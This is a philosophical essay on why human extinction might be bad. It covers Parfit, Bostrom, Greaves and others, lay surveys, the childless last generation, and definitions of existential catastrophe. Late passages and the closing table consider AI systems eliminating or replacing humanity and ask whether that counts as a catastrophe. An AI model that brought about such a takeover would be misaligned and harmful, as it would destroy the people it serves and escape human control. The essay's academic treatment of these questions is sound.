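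Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The effect of the reminder supports this, although a reminder also hints at what the questioner thinks is important. The result for the version with a very good future is harder to interpret, because participants also read that the survivors would certainly recover and that extinction would erase all human knowledge and culture. Some people who answered the plain version may have doubted that the world would recover after losing 80% of its population, in which case they could disagree with Parfit about the outcomes without disagreeing about ethics.

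The zebra result also has more than one explanation. The researchers included a version about animals because they expected people to focus less on the immediate harm when the victims were not human. But participants would not have expected zebras to produce great science, and probably few were adding up the happiness of future zebras. Some may have thought it bad for a species to disappear, whatever its future would have contained. If people feel the same way about humans, they have a reason to regret our extinction that neither of Parfit's two groups mentions.

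Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people why extinction would be bad, but did not ask about the two differences. In two American surveys and one Chinese one, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. American participants rated a list of reasons and most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first of these resembles the concern of Parfit's second group, although participants may have been thinking more of past progress than of future progress.

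Few of these participants seem to have reasoned the way Bostrom does in his calculation. Americans in one of the surveys ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, below healthcare and poverty but above transport. The median American said extinction would need a 30% chance of happening this century to deserve the top place, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Training a separate group of Americans for ten to fifteen minutes in how to multiply probabilities by stakes did not make them give preventing extinction higher priority.

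Parfit seems to have been right about most people's first reactions, but surveys like these can't tell us whether those reactions are mistaken. They are more useful for finding out where people stop following the argument. Many had apparently not thought about the second and third steps until prompted. The fifth step is a more lasting obstacle. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Nearly a quarter of the British participants still thought the first difference greater when told that recovery and a wonderful future were guaranteed. Some may have misread the question, but others may well think that people who never exist lose nothing.

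None of the versions mentioned anyone who might take humanity's place. The 77% who agreed with Parfit about the very good future could have been thinking of a future for humans, or of a good future for whoever lived in it.

### Whether the future has to be human

Parfit's wording in 1984 suggests that he had a human future in mind. He writes of destroying "mankind" and of "civilized human history", and he treats the death of the last human as the end of that history. We can infer little from this about whether the species itself mattered to him, because there was nobody to succeed us in 1984. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the sooner an extinction happens, the more likely it is that the end of *Homo sapiens* would also be the end of humanity in any wider sense. A nuclear war that killed everyone next year would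 end both, but in the distant future our descendants may have changed so much that they no longer belong to our species, and *Homo sapiens* could then end while humanity in the wider sense continued.

Parfit's reasons show what would be lost in extinction more clearly than his word "mankind" does. The happiness that a classical utilitarian adds up doesn't have to be human. If 10^16 equally happy beings of some other kind lived in place of Bostrom's future humans, a classical utilitarian would see no loss.

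It is a little harder to say the same of achievements. A proof is still a proof if a non-human finds it. Art depends more on the senses and lives of its makers, so another species would probably never write anything like a human novel, but it might produce something equally good that we could not appreciate. Parfit describes moral progress as "the continued advance towards a wholly just world-wide community", and only beings who inherited our institutions, or at least knew our history, could *continue* that advance, though others could build a just community of their own. Since Parfit's stated reason is that the highest achievements lie ahead, not that we should complete them, an equally good community built by others would seem to count.

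His later work on population ethics points the same way. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe a view Parfit called perfectionism, on which losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if people gain more welfare overall. The best things include the finest creative activity and aesthetic experience, and the best relationships between people. Parfit saw serious objections to the view and once called it "crazy", but he kept returning to the worry behind it, that such things would disappear "from the world", which would not happen if non-humans had them.

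Parfit also didn't think that being a person was a matter of biology. *Reasons and Persons* opens with the remark that when he simply does what he wants, he is like his cat, and is not using an ability that only persons have. Near the end of the book, he rejects the view that what matters in a person's survival is the continued existence of a particular brain. Mere animals have that kind of continuity too, he says, whereas "what matters is what makes us persons". He was discussing the survival of individuals, so this doesn't settle what matters in the survival of humanity. But given his view about brains, he seems unlikely to have thought that what matters in humanity's survival is a particular genome.

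In his last books, Parfit explicitly allowed for successors. In 2011 he wrote that we would soon have greater powers to transform "ourselves and our successors". In another passage from that work, quoted in Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he urged rich people to take care of the planet "so that it continues to support intelligent life". In the third volume of *On What Matters*, published shortly after his death, Parfit (2017) hoped that "our descendants or successors" would end the risks to our survival by spreading through the galaxy, and that "future humans, or supra-humans" would achieve great goods we cannot yet imagine. Our descendants would already be our successors, so he presumably added "or successors" to include beings who were not our offspring, or at least to avoid excluding them. He did not say which beings he had in mind, or whether it would matter how they came to replace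 us.

Parfit also wrote that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, "it matters even more whether we shall have descendants or successors". This would make little sense if he cared about *Homo sapiens* for its own sake. A parent doesn't have less reason to want their child to live because other children exist, and someone equally attached to humanity would not think its survival less important because another galaxy had a civilization.

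The remark doesn't follow from simply adding up happiness either. If our future would contain 10^16 good lives, losing it would reduce the total by that number whether or not anyone lives in another galaxy. The remark could make sense if extra good lives added less value when there are already many, but Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit rejected this idea. Two other explanations are more promising. Other rational beings might eventually settle the places we would have settled, so our extinction would reduce the total number of lives by less. Or Parfit may have been thinking of the highest achievements, which would be lost entirely if we were alone but might still come about elsewhere if we were not. On either explanation, our survival matters partly because there may be nobody else who could do what we or our successors could do.

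Parfit's case against extinction is therefore almost entirely about a long future of happy lives and great achievements, rather than about our species itself. *Homo sapiens* matters so much because, as far as we know, no one else is in a position to begin that future. How much worse the 100% war is than the 99% war then depends partly on what would happen on Earth after we were gone. If there were a 50% chance that another species would later have a future as good as ours could have been, the loss that Parfit thought so great would be half as large in expectation.

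## A last generation that chooses long lives and no children

Both of Parfit's wars kill billions of people, which makes it hard to tell how much of our horror at them concerns the future they would prevent. The last paper he wrote, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017), begins with a case in which no one is killed. Parfit imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when these people die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether they would have acted wrongly.

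He submitted the paper on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. Though unfinished, it clearly states his view that it would probably be "very much worse" if there were no future people, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. Nobody in the case dies early or in pain, so in Torres's terms nothing is bad about Going Extinct, and we have only Being Extinct to judge.

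Sidgwick had reached the same verdict more than a century earlier. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he called "a universal refusal to propagate the human species" the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. He thought any one person may still stay celibate, partly because that person can safely assume that enough others will have children. The people in Parfit's case can't rely on this assumption if they know what everyone else is choosing. If they don't know, each of them might choose the long life expecting others to have children, and humanity would die out by mistake.

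### Why it might not be bad at all

Parfit expected two very different groups to disagree with him. Pessimists think that most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to start new ones. Some optimists think that most lives are well worth living, but accept two principles that he calls narrow:

- **Narrow Telic Principle:** one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one.
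- **Narrow Deontic Principle:** an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one.

The first is the person-affecting view of outcomes, and the second applies the same idea to conduct. Together they imply that the last generation neither made the outcome worse nor acted wrongly, because its choice is worse for no one. The philosopher David Boonin, whom Parfit discusses at length, rejects the first principle but accepts the second. He could say that ending history made things much worse and still deny that anyone did wrong.

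Parfit thought both principles "deeply mistaken", but not obviously so. We may well doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

### Clare's two possible children

His reply begins with three women who each face a decision about a child. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Refusing would clearly be wrong, because it would be much worse for that child. Sarah is not pregnant, and any child she had would have the same disease. The disease has no effects before it kills, so the child would probably have a life well worth living, and most people think Sarah may have a child. If Clare conceives now, her child will live to forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty.

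Most people think Clare should wait, but it is hard to say who would be worse off if she didn't. The child who lives to forty has a good life, and would never have existed if Clare had waited. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*, and it also arises on a much larger scale. Suppose we choose a cheap energy policy that will cause floods and droughts several centuries from now and kill many people. The policy will also gradually change who has children with whom, and when, so its victims would never have existed if we had chosen a cleaner one. Because the cheap policy is worse for none of them, the narrow principles imply that it makes nothing worse and cannot be wrong.

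If Clare ought to wait, it can matter who comes to exist even though nobody is worse off. That one case is enough to refute a principle that rules this out universally, so the optimists need a better defence of the last generation than the fact that it has no victims.

But Clare's case doesn't show that the last generation made anything worse. Clare has one child either way and chooses only which child it will be. The last generation chooses whether there will be a great many more people or none. Parfit treats these as separate questions and says that many people have no settled view about the second. Someone can consistently think that if there is going to be another person, a longer-lived person would be better, without thinking it better that there be another person at all. On that view, Clare should wait, Sarah may do as she likes, and ending history by choice is no loss.

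If having no child were exactly as good as having the child who lives to forty, and exactly as good as having the one who lives to eighty, it would make no difference which child Clare had, and she would have no reason to wait. Mogensen explains that the philosopher John Broome used an argument of this form against the idea that adding good lives is neutral. Defenders of the idea can reply that an outcome with an extra good life is neither better nor worse than one without it, but not exactly as good either.

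### The benefit of existing

To move from Clare's case to extinction, Parfit argues that existing can be a benefit. Coming to exist with a life worth living is good for someone, although never existing would not have been worse for them. He calls this an *existential benefit*, a term he takes from Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who later edited Parfit's unfinished draft.

Many people deny that causing someone to exist can benefit them, because they think a benefit has to leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit answers with a case in which Sam will either exist and suffer for fifty years or never exist. Almost everyone agrees that it would be worse if Sam existed. But if he never existed, there would be no Sam for whom that was better. His life must therefore be bad for him in itself, not just worse for him than the alternative. If a wretched life can be bad for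 someone in this way, Parfit sees no reason why a happy life can't be good for them in the same way. He allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but only as a matter of degree.

This leads Parfit to what he calls the Wide Principle. An outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the alternative would have benefited different people. Clare's first possible child would gain less from a life of forty years than her second would from a life of eighty. Similarly, the long lives would benefit the last generation much less than humanity's survival would benefit the vast number of people who would come later. In a talk that used the same case, Parfit said that ending history would be "very much less good for very many future people". That can't be quite right, since those people would never exist.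 The paper instead compares what the last generation would get with what others would have got.

The size of the difference depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Eight billion people who each live for a thousand years live eight trillion years in total. A constant population of eight billion with ordinary lifespans would live the same total over a thousand years. So if an asteroid were certain to end human history in a thousand years, the childless choice would not reduce the total years of life. If each year were equally good, Parfit would have to call that choice better. He thinks it is better for one person to live to eighty than for two people to live to forty, because the same sum of benefits goes to fewer people, who each get more.

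If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, the childless choice loses a thousand times as much life as it contains, and if humanity would have lasted a billion years, it loses a million times as much. Parfit's final version of the Wide Principle counts both the total benefit and the benefit to each person, and gives more weight to the second. He would prefer a million people with lives at level 1,000 to a hundred billion people at level 1, although the larger population has a hundred times as much total welfare. The last generation's lives are about twelve times as long as ordinary ones, which is a considerable benefit to each person. Parfit doesn't say how much more weight this benefit should get, but a millionfold difference in the total would presumably outweigh it.

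Parfit has a weaker case for saying that the last generation acts *wrongly*. Against Boonin, he argues that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for no one and has no other moral flaw. Clare has such an alternative, because she only has to wait two months, but the last generation does not, because each parent would lose more than nine hundred years of life by having children. Later in the paper, Parfit allows that we may sometimes have to do what makes the outcome worse. If Jack is seventy and about to die, perhaps we ought to give him one more year rather than arrange for the next person who comes to exist to live twenty years longer. Parfit still says that ending history would be wrong, but he doesn't explain why the parents' sacrifice would not excuse it. A possible answer is that only a small minority would have to give up the long life for humanity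 to continue.

### Losses that nobody lives to suffer

McMahan goes further than Parfit and thinks human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) examines his reasons. McMahan uses a case from Jonathan Glover in which a pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have welfare 10 if they all take the pill. If many of them don't, existing people have welfare 8, and a great many later people live with welfare 10. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse. Since it is better for everyone alive, he concludes that the explanation must lie in the people who will now never exist. In his view, they matter for their own sakes even if they are never born, and a good life would have benefited them.

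Roberts accepts all of this but still finds a gap in the argument, because a person can matter even if some of their losses don't. On her *loss distinction thesis*, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. If a car hits a child, the child's loss counts against the outcome in which it happens. A possible child who never exists also loses something, in Roberts's way of speaking, but that loss has no moral weight. In practice, this means that we don't have to have children but must do well by any we have.

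The thesis also gives Roberts an answer to arguments like the one about Sam. McMahan, like Parfit, reasons that if a child's misery counts against creating it, a child's happiness must count in favour. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers its loss, whereas the happy child who is never created does not exist in the world where it misses out. This gives a reason for treating the two cases differently, as McMahan acknowledges the common-sense view does in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024).

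Roberts's position has trouble with a case from McMahan, who imagines a planet that we could populate with an enormous number of people. Most would have very good lives, but a small minority would have lives worse than nothing. If the happiness of the majority counts for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty, which McMahan finds absurd. Roberts agrees that we may populate it, because each possible settler would face a gamble well worth taking, much like a risky treatment that a parent might accept for their own child. But she still ranks the settled planet, with its miserable minority, below the empty one. So although she describes herself as neutral about extinction, the same reasoning implies that a human future containing any wretched lives would be worse than extinction, other things equal, even if we were free to bring it about.

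Clare's case is also a problem for Roberts, who holds that an outcome can be worse only if someone who exists in it could have been better off in some available alternative. The child who lives to forty could not have lived longer, so on her view conceiving now makes nothing worse unless it is bad for Clare or somebody else. Anyone who is sure that Clare should wait must therefore reject this condition, but they need not accept McMahan's view of extinction.

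In a passage Roberts quotes, McMahan describes a dilemma for his own side. If we have only a weak reason to create a happy person, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If we have a strong reason to create one, we ought to have children far more often than most people will accept. The first problem may be less serious than it looks, because a reason too weak to require any couple to have a child could still be overwhelming when multiplied by ten million billion people, provided that such reasons add up.

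### What the last generation owes, and what it loses

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people to suffer or die, and psychologically traumatize some of them. She argues that only the last two are admissible. In the thousand-year case, if everyone freely takes the long life and is content with it, neither reason applies, so on this view the last generation has wronged nobody. Palazzi (2014), in *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?*, similarly concludes that moral philosophers have yet to give a promising explanation of why extinction through an end to reproduction would be wrong.

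Parfit grants that this way of thinking has moral force. We can't owe anything to people who never exist, and they can't complain. But he replies that morality also includes giving people reasons to be grateful, which we can do only by benefiting someone. He adds that T. M. Scanlon, whose version of contractualism he has in mind, does not claim that the theory covers all of morality. Contractualism is a theory about wrongness, so Finneron-Burns could be right that the last generation wrongs no one, and Parfit could also be right that the outcome is much worse.

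Contractualists still have to take account of the last generation's distress, which may be greater than Parfit's description suggests. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, compares our dismay at imminent extinction to that of people who planned to have children and find they cannot. Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks this is the best available account of how extinction could be bad for people it does not kill. Much of what we care about, from research to political movements, needs later people to carry it on. People with a thousand years ahead of them could finish much of it themselves, but in their last century they too would have nobody to hand it on to.

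Lenman does not think this gives us an impartial reason to postpone extinction. The universe will not stay habitable forever, so some generation has to be the last. From an impersonal standpoint, he says, it makes "no very obvious difference" when the misfortune comes. This seems right about the misfortune itself, which occurs once in every possible history, but histories differ in how many good lives come before the end. Everyone dies exactly once too, and we don't usually conclude that the timing makes no difference. To show that the date of extinction is unimportant, Lenman also needs the claim that extra good lives don't make a history better.

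Handfield observes that it is always in the last generation's interest for humanity to carry on. Postponing extinction benefits whoever would otherwise have been last, and it is not worse for those who become the last instead, because they would not otherwise have existed. He regards these interests as our most powerful reasons to prolong the species, but they are mainly partial reasons, since they depend on particular people's attachments and projects. He expects impartial reasons to count against continuing eventually, because the longer humanity lasts, the likelier it is to reach conditions in which new lives would be too wretched to be worth creating. Its last members might then have an impartial duty to stop having children, even though their personal reasons would still favour having them.

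### Whether the future would be worth having

Pessimists think we have already reached that point. Some of them give priority to suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. Taken literally, this means that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, a view few philosophers now hold. Childless extinction would then seem ideal, because it would end human suffering without hurting anyone. Mogensen points out that it would not end the suffering of other animals, so someone who holds this view should want the end of every creature that can suffer, and may have no special reason to want ours.

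Others reach a similar conclusion from the common-sense view that Roberts defends. If humanity continues, at least a few future people will be miserable. Their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of everyone else counts for nothing, so it seems better to stop. Mogensen replies that a bad thing and a neutral thing need not add up to something bad. He compares four outcomes for three people, where a dash means that the person never exists:

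| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 1 | – |

B adds two lives worth living to A, so on the common-sense view B is not worse than A. C seems better than B, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If C were worse than A, B would be even worse than A, which the common-sense view rules out. So C can't be worse than A, even though it adds a miserable life. One can therefore hold the common-sense view without welcoming extinction.

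The argument also works in reverse, against the claim that survival is better. On the common-sense view, D is no better than A, even though in D Afryea is better off and there is one more life worth living. This is because an outcome in which Afryea and Beom-seok both had 5 would be better than D but, on that view, no better than A. If continuing the species brings some other good, such as the completion of a science, the neutral lives that come with it may cancel that good out.

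The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known pessimist, applies an asymmetry to each life separately. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. Suppose a person has one period of bliss, worth 5, and then one of mild suffering, worth −1. Benatar says the suffering is a disadvantage compared with never existing, while the bliss is no advantage, so this person would have been better off never being born. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that it would be better if there were "no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)".

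Mogensen finds the same mistake here. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, say with welfare of 1 in each of two periods, would be no worse than never existing. But a life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second is surely better for a person than that, unless it is never worth putting up with a little pain for much greater happiness. So it can't be worse than never existing either. Mogensen's objection shows that Benatar's argument fails as it stands, although it doesn't show that most lives are good.

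The harm we do to animals may be a better reason for pessimism, because it doesn't depend on any unusual theory of value. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, in conditions that some writers describe as the worst endured by any farm animal. Two economists whom Mogensen cites disagree, and conclude that the birds lead short, dull lives without suffering on a large scale. The welfare of wild animals is even harder to assess. Populations of land vertebrates shrank by an average of 28% in forty years, which is a serious loss if those animals have good lives, but counts in our favour if most of their lives contain more suffering than pleasure. Our descendants may also be the only creatures able to save other animals when the Sun eventually makes Earth uninhabitable.

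About 84% of people in a worldwide survey called themselves very or quite happy, though Benatar thinks such reports are exaggerated. A society that could keep its members healthy for a thousand years could presumably also spare its children most of the diseases that make lives wretched today. Parfit similarly says that the pessimists' view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors "would be able to prevent most human suffering".

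In *On What Matters*, Parfit considered whether the future would be good enough to outweigh its suffering and gave a hesitant yes, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". Parfit's verdict on the last generation therefore depends on a forecast as well as on his principles, and he was much less sure of the forecast. Owen Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, raises a different doubt about relying on a total. A dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a utopia if it were large enough or lasted long enough, yet most people would think losing the dystopia much less of a tragedy.

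### If someone else inherits the Earth

Now suppose that as the last of the thousand-year people die, other intelligent beings take their place and flourish for as long as humanity could have. The last generation is then choosing between two sets of future lives, rather than between many future lives and none, so its position is much closer to Clare's. Those who think Clare should have the child with the longer life, even though nobody would be worse off if she didn't, have the same kind of reason to prefer whichever set would live better. They can hold this view without agreeing that extra lives make an outcome better, so the main gap in Parfit's argument matters much less here. Parfit writes about benefits to "people", but his argument that existing can be good for someone would apply equally to a non-human whose life was worth living.

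The optimists who accept the narrow principles see nothing bad in the empty world, so for them there is no loss for successors to make up for. Roberts would add that once successors exist, or are going to, avoidable harm to them counts in full. For Lenman and Handfield, much depends on whether the successors would take any interest in what we had started. The last generation would be spared some grief if a later civilization finished our science and looked after our libraries, but might be spared very little if that civilization flourished without knowing about us.

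Benatar would think it worse if successors arrived, because conscious life would continue after us and the successors would feel some pain, however well they flourished.

Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes, on the assumption, which he said most people shared, that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If the Earth passed to beings whose happiness was at least as great as ours, that assumption would no longer support his verdict, and by his own theory the refusal might not be a crime.

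## Bostrom's definition: the loss of Earth-originating intelligent life

If other beings could live the happy future that a childless last generation gives up, human extinction and the loss of that future are two different disasters. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named the second separately. His definition of an existential risk does not mention *Homo sapiens* and covers any risk that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe.

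Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A person can endure the theft of a car, a country can endure a recession, and the whole world can endure a thinner ozone layer. The victims of a fatal car crash or a genocide cannot endure their loss, and an existential risk threatens the whole world with a loss of that kind. Some losses of this kind leave their victims alive. Bostrom's examples for individuals include a lifetime prison sentence, which permanently takes away the sort of life a person hopes for. Humanity could live through an existential catastrophe in the same way.

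In 2002 Bostrom sorted these catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, humans survive but never reach "posthumanity", a stage at which they would have much greater abilities than ours. In a shriek, they reach it in a form that realizes only a very small part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value. People who like humans as they are may question why never becoming posthuman should count as a catastrophe.

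By 2013, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, relied less on this hope. In his revised definition, an existential risk threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the old categories with four classes:

- *Human extinction:* humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
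- *Permanent stagnation:* humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because civilization levels off, collapses for good, or keeps collapsing and recovering.
- *Flawed realization:* humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and nobody can put this right.
- *Subsequent ruination:* humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them for good, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials.

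Technological maturity means having nearly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. The term describes what a civilization can do, whatever sort of beings live in it. We can therefore tell whether humanity has died out or stagnated without making a value judgement, but we need one to recognize a flawed realization or a ruination. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out when the universe can no longer support life.

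Bostrom also changed his mind about whether extinction must be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In his 2002 paper, he assumed that existing is no worse than not existing, and conceded that if this were false, a collective decision to stop having children would not be an existential disaster. His 2013 definition includes every premature extinction, even if some theories of value imply that it does little harm, and even if another intelligent species later evolves. Under that definition, Benatar could agree that the people who choose a thousand years of life and no children bring about an existential catastrophe, and still be glad that they do.

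### Why "humanity" is wider than the species

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where intelligent beings are those capable of language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". Biologists often classify two populations as one species if their members can interbreed. If our descendants changed so much over a million years that they could no longer have children with us, *Homo sapiens* would have gone extinct by that test, even though no generation lost anything and every child along the way had human-looking parents who loved it.

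In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) makes the same point with an imaginary species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which evolves from us and is wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are. If "existential risk" meant a risk to *Homo sapiens*, we would have to class this development as a disaster. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

The example is convincing, but it doesn't fully support Bostrom's definition. The members of *Gedanken experimentus* are our descendants and would have inherited our languages and institutions, however much they had altered them. Anyone who cares about their own grandchildren has some reason to care about these creatures. A machine civilization that replaced us next year might have none of these connections to us, yet it would also count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Someone can agree that interbreeding is morally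 unimportant and still think that descent or cultural inheritance matters greatly.

Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, since some of the best possible futures may depend on one. A world government that kept *Homo sapiens* healthy, numerous and biologically unchanged forever could then be causing an existential catastrophe.

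Greaves and MacAskill (2021) draw the boundary differently. In *The case for strong longtermism*, they argue that the effects of our actions on the far future matter more than their effects on the present. They use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including descendants that belong to another species or are not biological. Unlike Bostrom, they require moral status, so an intelligent machine without it would not be human in their sense. But they also discuss takeovers by artificial superintelligence, in which AI systems might eliminate human beings altogether, under the heading of "non-extinction" outcomes. They explain that such a future could still contain an enormous number of beings, perhaps almost all of them AIs, whose wellbeing would matter morally.

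### From the human species to Earth-originating life

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) thinks Bostrom's definition is probably the most cited. She develops her own by starting with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and correcting its flaws.

The simplest candidate, human extinction, has some appeal even from an impartial point of view. Greaves thinks humans have a significantly higher capacity for well-being than most other species. We are also the only species on Earth intelligent enough to have developed technologies that greatly increase our numbers and living standards, and the only one with a realistic prospect of settling other planets. Our extinction would therefore probably destroy more expected value than any other species' extinction. But these reasons depend on our abilities, so they would apply equally to beings of any other ancestry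 with the same abilities.

Greaves adds to the definition that the extinction must be *premature*, because humanity has to end at some point. She also replaces "human species" with intelligent and sentient life on Earth. She uses "sentient" for beings with experiences that can go well or badly for them. If intelligent and sentient beings replaced us, whether we had made them or they had evolved from a competing species, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view.

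Then she removes the requirement that this life be on Earth. If Earth became uninhabitable after our descendants had built equally happy settlements elsewhere, nothing terrible would have happened. But she specifies that the life must originate on Earth, because otherwise a civilization in a distant galaxy would prevent the death of everyone here from being an existential catastrophe. Those aliens would be just as happy whether we lived or died, so their happiness does not reduce the loss. The definition becomes *the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life*. The beings' origin matters only because it identifies the future at stake. Greaves does not claim that a life is better for having begun on Earth.

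In a footnote, Greaves describes a case that this definition handles badly. Suppose AI systems without any experiences replace humanity, and then create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe. On her account, it matters more fundamentally that many beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future.

Suppose the machines fill a thousand planets with contented animals that never learn to speak. Intelligence survives in the machines and sentience in the animals, but Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient has ended. If the animals' total welfare is high enough, the total view implies that little or nothing has been lost. Someone who cares about friendship, art and moral progress would disagree. In Greaves's footnote, intelligence is valuable only because it helps to bring about good lives, but for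 Parfit's second group it is also part of what makes some lives so valuable.

### From extinction to lost value

Greaves's more serious complaint about the repaired definition is that humanity could lose most of its future without dying out. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level forever. A totalitarian government might make life wretched for most people and use advanced technology to stay in power permanently. Extreme climate change might greatly reduce the number of people Earth can support, without making extinction happen any sooner.

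Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a regime from which nobody can escape. After several thousand years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If we define the catastrophe as extinction, we have to say the volcano caused it, even though the regime had already destroyed most of the future's value.

This could be called a loss of potential, as in Bostrom's definition, but Greaves finds "potential" hard to define. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown does not reduce it, because the best future could still happen. If it is what we would achieve by acting as well as possible, most of it also survives under a dictatorship, because the problem is that people are not acting well. She concludes that potential makes sense here only if it means *expected value*,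 the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each is.

In her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Humanity" is again short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value if some event C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. C is an existential catastrophe if

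E − E_C > α × (E − E_X)

and the loss is permanent. The fraction α has no exact value, and Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

Suppose the future is worth 100 now and 0 if we go extinct. A dictatorship then takes over. It has a 99% chance of lasting for ever, which would make the future worth 0.1, and a 1% chance of being overthrown, which would restore the value to 100. The expected value falls to 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.1. The loss is about 99, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%. If people later lose their last chance of escape, the expected value falls from 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of about nine tenths of what remained. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who proposed a simpler definition based on expected value, would call that a second existential catastrophe.

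The event must also cause the loss, not just reveal it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose inner circle secretly knows that nobody will ever be able to remove it. When the public finds out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took power. So E_C must reflect what the event would cause, not what we would learn from it.

Greaves requires permanence because of a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates more people this century than would ever live after 2200, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would. Greaves thinks we might still want to exclude the case, though it would be no less terrible, so that the term covers only realistic cases, which make the whole future worse.

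The formula works only if survival is better than extinction. Suppose a pessimist thinks the future is worth −10, compared with 0 for extinction, and sets α at 90%. The right-hand side is then −9. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −9, so it satisfies the inequality. Greaves acknowledges that she assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad, and that people who reject this need another benchmark. They may still find the concept useful, because many of them would agree that a permanent global tyranny would be a catastrophe.

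### Five outcomes

The table below applies the definitions to the same outcomes, on the assumption that only conscious beings have moral status. Each outcome begins long before humanity has achieved most of what it could. The new species and the conscious machines are at least as numerous as humans would have been, live at least as well, and survive as long.

| Outcome | Does *Homo sapiens* go extinct? | Do "humans" in Greaves and MacAskill's sense go extinct? | Does Earth-originating intelligent life end (Bostrom's "human extinction")? | Does Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life end (Greaves's repaired definition)? | Is it an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's 2013 definition? | Is it one on Greaves's preferred definition? |
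|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into a new species | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Conscious machines replace humans | Yes | No, if they count as our descendants | No | No | No | No |
| Unconscious machines replace humans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, a flawed realization | Yes, unless they create enough beings with good lives |
| Humans survive in permanent poverty | No | No | No | No | Yes, permanent stagnation | Yes, if most of the expected value is lost |
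| All life ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, human extinction | Yes |

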